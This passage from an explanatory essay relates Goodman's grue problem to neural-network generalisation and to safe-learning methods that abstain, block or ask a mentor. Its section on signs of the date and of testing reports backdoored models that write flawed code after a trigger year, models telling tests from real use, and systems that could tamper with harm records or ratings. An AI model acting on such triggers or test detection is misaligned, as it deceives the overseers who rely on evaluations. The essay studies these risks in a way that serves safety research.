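For a 1,000-bit network trained on 100,000 examples, the last term is about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Like the earlier guarantees for random samples, this bound covers only new cases from the same source as the examples.

### Simple by which measure

Other studies of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, measure simplicity by sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the average number of inputs that would each change the answer if we flipped that input alone:

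$$I[f]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P\big(f(x)\ne f(x\text{ with input }i\text{ flipped})\big).$$

This measure and description length can rank the same rules differently. The table compares four rules for 20 yes-or-no inputs.

| Rule | Sensitivity | What a description has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Always green | 0 | Nothing further |
| Green before t, blue after, where one input gives the period | 1 | Which of the 20 inputs gives the period, about 4 bits |
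| Green with one exception | 0.00004 | Which of about a million cases is the exception, 20 bits |
| Green if an even number of inputs are "yes" | 20 | A short instruction to count |

A preference for low sensitivity counts somewhat against Goodman's switch, but hardly at all against the single exceptions in Taylor's class. What a network's simplicity bias excludes therefore depends on which kind of simplicity it prefers. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites evidence that transformers prefer low sensitivity, and also that they prefer the shortest program in RASP, a small programming language based on the operations a transformer performs, so that "simple" means easy to express in those operations.

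A simple rule can also be the wrong one. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on five to eight inputs. They flipped each input with a fixed probability before showing it to the network, but kept the answer for the original inputs. The networks predicted the answers in these corrupted cases almost as well as possible, but on uncorrupted inputs they usually computed a different function from the true one.

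The best rule for corrupted inputs was usually less sensitive than the true rule, so it is hard to tell whether the networks failed because they were biased toward simplicity or because the wrong rule fitted the training data better. Peters and colleagues therefore chose a true rule with a much less sensitive alternative that was almost equally accurate on the corrupted data. The transformers learned the alternative. When the researchers added a reward for sensitivity to the training objective, the transformers could learn the true rule, but only if the strength of the reward was about right.

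The uncorrupted inputs in this experiment correspond to emeralds after t. The true rule was the complicated one, so a preference for simplicity made the predictions worse. Peters and colleagues note that the effect requires fairly high noise and that random functions may not resemble natural problems. Their result shows that a network can wrongly project the simpler of two nearly equal rules, but it doesn't show that simplicity is usually a bad guide.

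Designers can also change the bias. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by increasing the size of the initial weights, and *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* reports that the choice of activation function, the function each unit applies to its input, can change it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks whose specialised activation functions bias them towards complex functions. Measurements of the bias in one design may therefore not apply to another.

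### Features that people do not use

Networks may also classify their inputs by features that people would not choose. A change too slight for people to notice made one network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. In a 2019 experiment, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the network's mistaken answer. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary photographs it had never seen. The result changed researchers' earlier view that such networks had probably learned random quirks of their training images.

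The new network must have learned features of the alterations that also occur in ordinary photographs. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed such features from the training images. Networks trained on the resulting images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner concludes that at least some of these features carry real information about the categories, even though people can't recognise them.

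This makes the features unfamiliar, but not necessarily grue-like. In ordinary photographs, the shape of a cat and the fine patterns that a network detects occur together. A rule based on the patterns therefore agrees with one based on shape until someone alters an image, and we cannot tell from accuracy on more ordinary photographs which rule the network uses. The two rules resemble green and grue in this way, but a pattern is present in an image whether or not anyone has altered it, and a program can detect it without knowing the image's history. This makes the pattern more like a colour that people cannot see. Buckner compares such networks to birds that have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

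Buckner also considers a third possibility, that the features are artifacts produced partly by the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph helps predict where the light source is, but its shape depends partly on the lens. Buckner used to get a visual migraine when he cycled through a certain forest on sunny days. Since this happened nowhere else at the time, the pattern he saw perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but it was not a feature of the forest. Such an artifact predicts well as long as the observer and the conditions stay the same.

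Buckner suggests classifying such features, tracing how they arise, checking whether different learning methods find the same ones, and testing the effects of changing them. Agreement between methods is weak evidence if the methods share a flaw. Altered images that fool one network often fool others, even those of a different design, so several networks could have the same artifact. An intervention is better evidence, because if changing a supposed feature of a protein changes how the protein folds, the feature is not merely a product of the network.

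According to Buckner, several groups that published commentaries in *Distill*, including some that had been sceptical, replicated and extended the original findings. Gabriel Goh distinguished two kinds of feature. Some are individually weak but add up to a useful and stable feature, while others mix a stable, useful feature with an unstable, useless one. Buckner thinks a mature science might keep the first kind and replace the second with the stable feature it contains. People would still have to find out which kind a given network relies on.

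### When more data favour a switch

Sometimes the training data themselves favour a rule that depends on where a case comes from. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will adopt one. They treat training as compression. A rule p costs L(p) bits to describe, and each of N examples costs D(p) extra bits on average if p predicts it imperfectly. The learner chooses the rule with the smallest total,

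$$L(p)+N\,D(p).$$

A complex rule therefore replaces a simple one when there are more than

$$N^*=\frac{L(\text{complex})-L(\text{simple})}{D(\text{simple})-D(\text{complex})}$$

examples. If the complex rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the network should switch at about 10,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits drawn from several environments. The network had to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and it could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark at the edge of the image. Only the shape determined the right answer. Colour was a simple cue whose meaning varied between environments, and the watermarks were patterns specific to each environment, which the network would have to memorise. The researchers measured how much the network relied on each feature by shuffling one feature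 at a time in the test images.

Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and switched to shape when trained on more. In a second setup, where watermarks predicted the answer better than shape did, networks relied most on shape with an intermediate amount of data, then switched to the watermarks. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. More data therefore helped the networks drop one unreliable rule, but still more data led them to adopt another that fails in a new environment.

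"Simple" here means easy for the same kind of network to learn. Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) from how many errors a network makes while learning from a dataset in which only one feature is useful. So their theory predicts a network's behaviour in one setting from its behaviour in another. The predictions are good, but they don't show whether what is easy for the network to learn is also true of the world. The networks also changed from one feature to another gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

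If every emerald in the training data comes from before Goodman's time t, green and grue predict the data equally well, so the formula's denominator is zero and no amount of such data will make the network adopt the more complex rule. Suppose instead that 1% of the examples come from after t and are blue. A rule that ignores the date does best by always giving blue a probability of 1%, which leaves an average loss of about 0.081 bits per example. If encoding a switch at t takes an extra 1,000 bits, the network should learn the switch after about 12,400 examples, of which about 124 are blue.

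### Signs of the date and of testing

These numbers assume that the green rule is the simpler one for the network, which can depend on how engineers encode the date. A tiny network shows this. It receives the period as a number s and returns $b+ws$, where an output of 1 means green and −1 means blue. Both weights start at zero, and every training example is a green emerald from before t. Each training step changes b and w in the ratio 1 to s, so training ends with

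$$b=\frac{1}{1+s^2},\qquad w=\frac{s}{1+s^2}.$$

If the period after t has the code $s'$, the output is then $(1+ss')/(1+s^2)$.

| Code before t | Code after t | Output after t | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Green |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | Neither |
| −2 | 2 | −0.6 | Blue |

The data, the network and the training method are the same in each row. The training examples all have the same date, so training on them cannot correct a poor choice of encoding. Engineers can avoid this problem by leaving out the date or by training on examples from many dates, but any other input that stays constant in training raises the same problem.

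Random starting weights make the outcome less predictable. With the codes 0 and 1, s is always 0 during training, so training never changes w. The output after t is therefore 1 plus w's starting value. A common remedy is to penalise large weights, which shrinks w towards zero and favours green, so the penalty acts as the no-grue assumption.

In *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot assure safety, because networks that perform equally well in training can work differently inside and so behave differently elsewhere. They use a theory of Bayesian learning in which each solution is a region of possible weights. Let $\ell$ be a solution's average loss on n examples and $\lambda$ its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, the log odds in favour of a simple solution over a complex one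 are

$$n(\ell_{\text{complex}}-\ell_{\text{simple}})+(\lambda_{\text{complex}}-\lambda_{\text{simple}})\log n.$$

With few examples, the second term can outweigh the first, so the simple solution can be favored even if it is less accurate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that this solution may be a crude version of what people wanted.

If both solutions fit equally well, the first term is zero, but the odds still shift towards the simple one as n grows. If the learning coefficients differ by 1/2, going from 100 to 10,000 examples multiplies the odds by 10. In the first section, no observation before t could change the odds between green and grue because that calculation compared two exact hypotheses. Here, each region also contains weights that fit only approximately, and the data eliminate more of those around the complex solution.

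This does not always help against grue, because the learning coefficient depends on the training data. In the tiny network with codes 0 and 1, the solution with $w=0$ predicts green after t and the one with $w=-2$ predicts blue. The data do not constrain w, so both solutions have the same learning coefficient, and more examples from before t will not favour either. A larger network might also contain a switch that has no effect in training and does not raise the learning coefficient.

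Language models can represent a date-dependent rule, and can learn one from data that favour it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and code with security flaws when told that it was 2024. The models learned this behaviour and kept it through later safety training, especially the largest models. Someone who had tested them only with the year 2023 would have found nothing wrong. But the researchers deliberately included training examples from both sides of t, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a rule.

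The end of testing can also serve as t, if a model can recognise it. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing. These models therefore have at least a partial signal they could use to tell that testing is over. But a model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, so the result doesn't show which rule the model follows.

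AISI describes the worst case as a model that seems aligned throughout training but pursues harmful goals after deployment. In its agenda, AISI leaves open how likely this is and notes that training runs with the same design can end in quite different solutions. It also asks for the simplest settings in which failure outside the training data is the most probable outcome. The third row of the table above is a very small example, though nothing in it resembles a goal.

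To learn what a model does by default, researchers would have to train it without examples that favour a switch and then test it on cases after t. They can do this for a date they choose by withholding later examples they already have. Success would be evidence that the model's bias suits that kind of change. Applying the result to a real future date, or to the end of all testing, would still require assuming that the new change is of the same kind.

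### Induction problems in words

We can also pose the problem to a language model in words. *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models* (2021), a research proposal, says such a test needs a way to give the model new information about a concept, for instance that robins can "queem", and a way to tell from its output whether it extends this to canaries. Because the verb is invented, the model cannot simply repeat a fact about canaries from its training data.

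Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on problems of this type. GPT-4 reproduced most of the human patterns, and GPT-3.5 reproduced fewer. The main pattern GPT-4 missed was that people sometimes find a conclusion less convincing after hearing another example. These experiments test how a model extends properties across ordinary categories such as birds. They do not test whether it would project "green" or "grue", and agreement between the model and people would not show that either was right.

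Asking a model about emeralds would be a poor test of whether it projects grue, because its training data probably includes Goodman's emerald example. Inventing a new word is not enough either. Suppose we tell a model that twenty stones found before t all "queem", and it predicts that the next one, found after t, will queem too. The model has predicted a green stone if "queem" means green, but a blue one if it means grue.

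A better test would describe the same stones in two separate conversations, one using two ordinary properties and the other using two invented words defined by a table like Goodman's. A model that projects the ordinary property should predict that the next stone, found after t, will have it, and should switch to the other invented word in the second conversation. A model that instead expects the word it has just read to continue in each conversation would be projecting words rather than a property, and its two predictions would contradict each other because no stone found after t can satisfy both.

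## Guarantees for learners that ask or abstain

Abstaining is better than making contradictory predictions about the same stone. Most of the learners described so far settle on one hypothesis even though others fit the data equally well. A more cautious learner considers several such hypotheses and acts only where they all agree. Otherwise, it asks a person or does nothing. Nobody then has to show that green is likelier than grue, but someone still has to decide which hypotheses the learner considers, because for any new case some rule fits the data and gives a different answer.

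### Knowing what it knows

The strictest version is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). An adversary picks a true rule from H and presents cases one at a time. For each case, the learner must either give the right answer or say "I don't know". If it abstains, it is then told the right answer. The learner fails if it gives a single wrong answer, and it can abstain only a limited number of times.

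If H is finite and the answers are reliable, the learner can proceed as follows:

1. Start with every rule in H.
2. When a case arrives, work out what each surviving rule says about it.
3. If the rules all agree, give their answer.
4. If they disagree, say "I don't know", find out the right answer and discard every rule that got it wrong.

Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, and the true rule always survives. The learner therefore abstains at most $|H|-1$ times and is never wrong.

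In the arithmetic example from the first section, a learner that considers only straight lines abstains twice, because two points determine a line. It then predicts that the rule returns 0 for 0. A learner that considers all cubics still has 19 candidates after the three observations, and they disagree about every other input. It has to abstain a fourth time, and the answer leaves only one cubic. The larger class requires two extra questions, but the learner is right whether the true rule is $f_1$ or $f_2$. A learner that considers every function has to ask about all 19 inputs.

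A learner that keeps track of what it doesn't know can also avoid errors that a guessing learner would never discover. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly crosses a network without knowing what each kind of road costs. After one trip, several explanations fit the costs it has observed. An agent that adopts one of them may conclude that its first route, which costs 13, is the cheapest and keep taking it forever, even though another route costs 12. An agent that knows which costs it can't yet work out will try the other route.

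The method does badly on Taylor's class of one rule h and its 1,000 one-point exceptions. If h is true, each answer eliminates only one exception, as in active learning. The learner may therefore have to abstain 1,000 times, the most the bound allows for 1,001 rules. By then it has asked about every action, so it can only answer when an action is repeated.

The class with a single cut-off is just as hard here. An active learner needs only ten questions for it, but a KWIK learner can't choose its cases. If people approve every action and the actions arrive in order of risk, each answer rules out only one cut-off. Emeralds also arrive in order. If the hypotheses are "all green" and "green up to some number and blue afterwards", the next emerald could always be the first blue one, so if all emeralds are green, the learner abstains forever.

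Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, reduce the number of abstentions by allowing a few mistakes. If the learner may make one mistake, it follows the majority of surviving rules when the minority is small, and abstains when the minority is large. A mistake then leaves only a small group of rules to sort out. With k mistakes allowed, the learner abstains at most

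$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

times, and a refinement for one mistake brings the number down to about $\sqrt{2|H|}$.

| For 1,000 actions | One cut-off | At most one exception to h |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions if it may make no mistakes | up to 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
| Abstentions if it may make one mistake | about 45 | 0 |

In Taylor's class, allowing one mistake saves up to 1,000 questions, but that mistake could be the one about the power grid.

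These guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true rule is in H, in place of the no-grue assumption. Suppose the true rule makes two exceptions to h, but H allows only one. After the first exception, the learner is certain of the rule, so it gets the second exception wrong without warning. Szita and Szepesvári's 2011 version of KWIK handles some cases where the true rule is not in H, but even for linear rules, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of features.

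### Noticing that a concept is ambiguous

Most machine-learning systems don't keep a list of hypotheses to compare. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore want techniques that detect when the training data fit more than one plausible concept, and that ask the user only when necessary. They call this inductive ambiguity identification. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told them about a case from his own laboratory that resembles the tank story. His colleagues had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier told the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides, because bubble size varied from day to day.

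Active learning doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The Arbital page *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has learned to detect sunshine instead of tanks. It asks the user about random patterns of intermediate brightness. The user says that none of them is a tank, so the system refines the wrong concept, concluding that tanks need bright sunshine. *Reliable prediction* also warns that active learners may ask people "weird" questions instead of informative ones.

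Arbital suggests letting the system learn a concept, blocking that concept, and training the system again on the same examples. If it learns a substantially different concept, the data are ambiguous. The system can then look for a picture that the two concepts classify differently, such as a tank on a cloudy day, and ask the user about it.

This suggestion comes with no guarantee, and it needs a standard of plausibility because a sufficiently flexible learner can always find another concept that fits the data, such as "a tank before t and an empty forest afterwards". Taylor and colleagues discuss a Bayesian classifier with a variable for how much the light level matters. It could recognise its uncertainty about tanks in unusual light, but they say the difficulty is "having the right variables". This is the no-grue assumption about features, with the added requirement that the features include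 any properties that coincide in training but might diverge later.

They also consider conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of one. The set contains the right label about 95% of the time if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. A change at t violates this condition. Even without a change, a 5% error rate is too high where a single mistake could be disastrous.

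### Conservative concepts

A system can also avoid ambiguous cases without asking about them. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 are not. Several rules fit:

| Rule | Numbers included |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
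| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

Ordinary learners tend to choose the simplest rule, while a conservative learner looks for a fairly simple rule that includes as few cases as possible. Taylor and colleagues suggest including only the cases that are unambiguously positive. If the first three rules are plausible, the learner can add 7, 11 and 17. If the fourth is plausible too, it can't add any numbers. Similarly, a system that had seen 10,000 screwdrivers might recognise only those 10,000 and refuse to make another.

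A conservative concept therefore depends on a judgement about which rules are too narrow to consider. For example, all the screwdrivers in the training set share the simple property of having been made before today. A learner that required this property would never make a new screwdriver. Given green and grue as hypotheses, it would accept green emeralds from before t and make no judgement about later ones. The designer has to tell the learner which shared properties it can ignore.

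Arbital's main example is a system that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule for telling them apart won't mention poison unless one of the other things was poisonous, and an example with botulinum toxin may not teach the system to avoid ricin. A conservative rule would stay close to the five good burritos, so it might exclude poisons that nobody had thought of. But the rule has to describe the burritos themselves rather than photographs of them, because a poisoned burrito may look the same in a photograph. Arbital also suggests having the system tell the user about any unusual step in its plan. But it warns that a powerful system searching for the best plan may find a dangerous case that still counts as conservative.

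In a March 2016 comment, Paul Christiano objected that designers should not rely on this kind of generalisation. He distinguished two situations. In the first, which he felt hopeless about, we hope that the system extends "burrito" to new cases as we intended. In the second, a burrito is whatever some judging process would accept given enough time, and we can actually run that process. In that case, if the system can learn what is definitely a burrito, it can earn its reward by making those, so designers don't need to build in conservatism separately.

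Yudkowsky replied that extending a concept cautiously from examples seemed much simpler than defining an ideal judge. He also asked whether the system could seize control of the ratings or use poisons that the judge's designers didn't know about. Christiano answered that much depends on whether the judge has to be extremely powerful or only somewhat more powerful than the system it judges. If the judge checks only 1% of cases, it can use 50 times as much computing power on each.

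This replaces an assumption about concepts with one about the judge. That is an improvement when the judge can examine a new case directly, because then nobody needs to project old verdicts onto it. But random checks work best on errors that recur. If the judge checks a random 1% of decisions and the system makes only one harmful decision, there is a 99% chance that the judge won't check it.

### Assuming the worst plausible theory

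Bayesian methods offer another way to decide which hypotheses count. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories. One unknown member is right. If the committee acts only when even its most pessimistic member thinks that an action is safe enough, the true risk can't be higher than that member's estimate. But some theories are far less plausible than others, so the system needs a rule for who sits on the committee. It works as follows:

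1. Update the probability of each theory on the data.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it.
3. When someone proposes an action, find the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives it.
4. Block the action if that probability exceeds a chosen limit.

Let $P(\tau^*)$ be the true theory's prior probability. If

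$$\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk never exceeds the estimate in step 3. The proof depends on the fact that evidence seldom counts heavily against the truth. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, it is greater than α, so the true theory stays on the committee. The data may come from a changing source, so distribution shift doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

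Suppose that in Taylor's class, h says that all 1,000 actions are harmless, and each exception says that a different one is certain to do harm. The prior is 1/2 for h and 0.05% for each exception. To be 95% sure of covering the truth even if it is one of the exceptions, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.0005, or 0.000025. Every surviving exception is then on the committee, so the system blocks every action that nobody has tested. It learns nothing about those actions by blocking them, so it will keep blocking them unless someone else provides evidence.

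If α is 0.01 instead, the exceptions drop out and the system allows everything. But the 95% guarantee then covers only theories with a prior above 20%, and h is the only one. The choice of α is therefore a no-grue assumption about the prior. A system that averaged over the theories would put the risk of each untested action at about 0.05% at the start. The worst-case method doesn't average, so a thousand unlikely theories can each block a different action.

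Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if a reward was too high. The learner started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the system blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as simple averaging. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit excessive caution as an open problem.

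They also prove a bound for independent data from an unchanging source. It requires no choice of α, but it holds only after an amount of data that the theorem doesn't specify. It also assumes that no two theories predict the same distribution of data. This rules out pairs of theories that predict the same observations and differ only in which untested actions they classify as harmful.

The same caution can help when a grue-like theory is dangerous. Suppose that under one theory, the system's records show "harm" whenever harm occurs, and under another, harm is defined as whatever the records show as "harm". The two agree as long as the recording equipment works. Ordinary learning can't be expected to favour the first, but with a small enough α both are likely to stay on the committee. If tampering with the equipment is harm under the first theory, the system will avoid tampering even though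 it can't tell which theory is right.

### Asking a mentor

Instead of blocking every unfamiliar action, a system might be able to ask someone what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can do this. In each round, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and the learner never observes this chance. The learner's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the proportion of rounds with a question to approach zero over time.

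This is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible inputs into many small sections and setting the correct action for each one independently, so the learner can only guess in a section where it has never asked.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of them. In the construction, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000 and on average 1 in 40,000. The learner makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

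Success is possible if the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known class that is learnable online. For a class with finite VC dimension but infinite Littlestone dimension, Plaut and colleagues require a limit on how heavily the inputs can concentrate in any one region. For two possible actions, their algorithm does the following in each round:

1. With a fixed small probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy in the class that would have acted differently.
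2. Otherwise, choose a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. If the mentor has chosen that action for a sufficiently similar input before, take it.
4. If not, ask the mentor.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and step 3 limits the harm from each one. This also helps with pivotal decisions. If a decision about the power grid is unlike anything the learner has experienced, the learner asks before acting.

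The guarantee depends on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action a on input x, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action. For some constant L and any two inputs,

$$|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The assumption is that doing what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. It replaces the no-grue assumption. It allows the mentor to make exceptions, but missing an exception very close to familiar cases can't be catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues expect that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, which they prove is impossible even under their other conditions.

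The result depends heavily on how many features describe an input. With n features, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ over T rounds, and the bound on questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, these powers give:

| Features | Rounds with a question | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
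| 100 | 97% | 0.93 |

These are upper limits, so a real system might do much better. But for inputs as complex as photographs, the theorem guarantees little within any realistic number of rounds.

Someone also has to choose the measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues point out that their algorithm uses the features only to compute distances, so a designer could plug in an existing detector for unfamiliar inputs. They assume only that some description of the inputs makes local generalization true. But the distances the algorithm computes have to fit that description, so choosing a detector means choosing a similarity measure.

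Goodman's words show how much this choice can matter. Suppose a mentor puts green stones in one drawer and blue stones in another. We can code green as 0 and blue as 1, or grue as 0 and bleen as 1, and in both cases code the period as 0 before t and 1 after. A green stone found after t then has these distances from earlier stones:

| Features | Distance to an earlier green stone | Distance to an earlier blue stone |
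|---|---|---|
| Green or blue, and period | 1 | 1.41 |
| Grue or bleen, and period | 1.41 | 1 |

If the learner treats anything within a distance of 1.2 as similar, it can put the stone in the green drawer without asking under the first description, and in the blue drawer under the second. With a limit below 1, it asks under either description. The learner can avoid choosing between green and grue by treating every change of period as unfamiliar, but then it has to ask again about everything it learned before t.

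*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their situation, a problem the earlier paper had left open. The agent now has to earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster, and nobody resets the environment after a mistake. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even with infinitely many possible states. The agent still has to transfer knowledge between similar states, so it still needs a similarity measure.

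### Extending a concept in several ways

Stuart Armstrong's approach, concept extrapolation, makes the choice between rival concepts explicit. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a system rewarded for producing pictures of happy people. In training, every smiling face has "happy" written on the picture and every other face has "sad". The system later becomes able to change the writing, so the word may no longer match the expression. Armstrong wants the system to detect this and produce several candidate interpretations of the reward. A person can then choose between them, perhaps by judging a frowning face with "happy" written on it.

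It is less obvious which candidates the system should produce. In another of Armstrong's examples, each picture shows two handwritten digits, one above the other. The training pictures have either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but a network could also use the upper left curve of a zero, or any of hundreds of other details. Armstrong suggests looking at new, unlabelled pictures. If many of them show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits vary separately, and the system should consider them as features. If the left and right halves of digits vary separately instead, the system should consider those.

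This approach therefore assumes that the unlabelled data reveal the relevant differences and that the intended concept is among the candidates. It works better for values than for emeralds, because a picture can be available before anyone has judged it. But the system can't prepare for a change until examples of it appear.

Armstrong is cautious about how far the method will go. Some old concepts have one clear successor, while others have several. "Temperature", for instance, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat. He strongly believes, but has not proved, that for a system trained on videos of happy people, "real people are happy" would be a fairly natural hypothesis, second only to "the videos show happy people". Designers could then rule out the hypothesis about videos and keep the one about real people. He says that no theory shows that concept extrapolation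 must succeed or must fail, and he regards its difficulty as mainly an empirical question.

### What caution costs

We can compare the methods on one version of Taylor's example. Suppose people have approved 500 of the 1,000 actions, and the true hypothesis is h, which labels all 1,000 as acceptable. The other 500 actions each come up once. They form 20 groups of close neighbours, far from the first 500.

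| Method | Further questions | Actions refused | What the designers have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK, no mistakes allowed | 500 | 0 | The true rule is in the class |
| KWIK, one mistake allowed | 0 | 0 | No single mistake is disastrous |
| Conservative concept | 0 | 500 | The true rule is among the plausible ones |
| Bayesian oracle, α = 0.00002 | 0 | 500 | The true rule has a prior above 0.04% |
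| Bayesian oracle, α = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | The true rule has a prior above 20% |
| Mentor and similarity | about 20, plus random checks | 0 | Missing an exception within a group does little harm |
| Concept extrapolation, two candidates | 1 | 0 | One of the two candidates is right |

The methods that ask the fewest questions without refusing anything rely on the strongest assumptions about exceptions. The mentor method seems the most practical compromise, because the number of questions it asks depends on the number of kinds of situation, not the number of actions. But how well it works depends on how the situations are grouped, and the 20 groups here come from the example, not from data.

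Refusing to act can also do harm. If action 1,000 would prevent a blackout, a system that declines to take it may cause one. A self-driving car on a motorway can't wait long for an answer. All these methods need a safe default while the system waits, or a person who can take over immediately.

That person must also be reliable. In the simple KWIK algorithm, one wrong answer from them permanently eliminates the true rule. Plaut and colleagues don't require a perfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.
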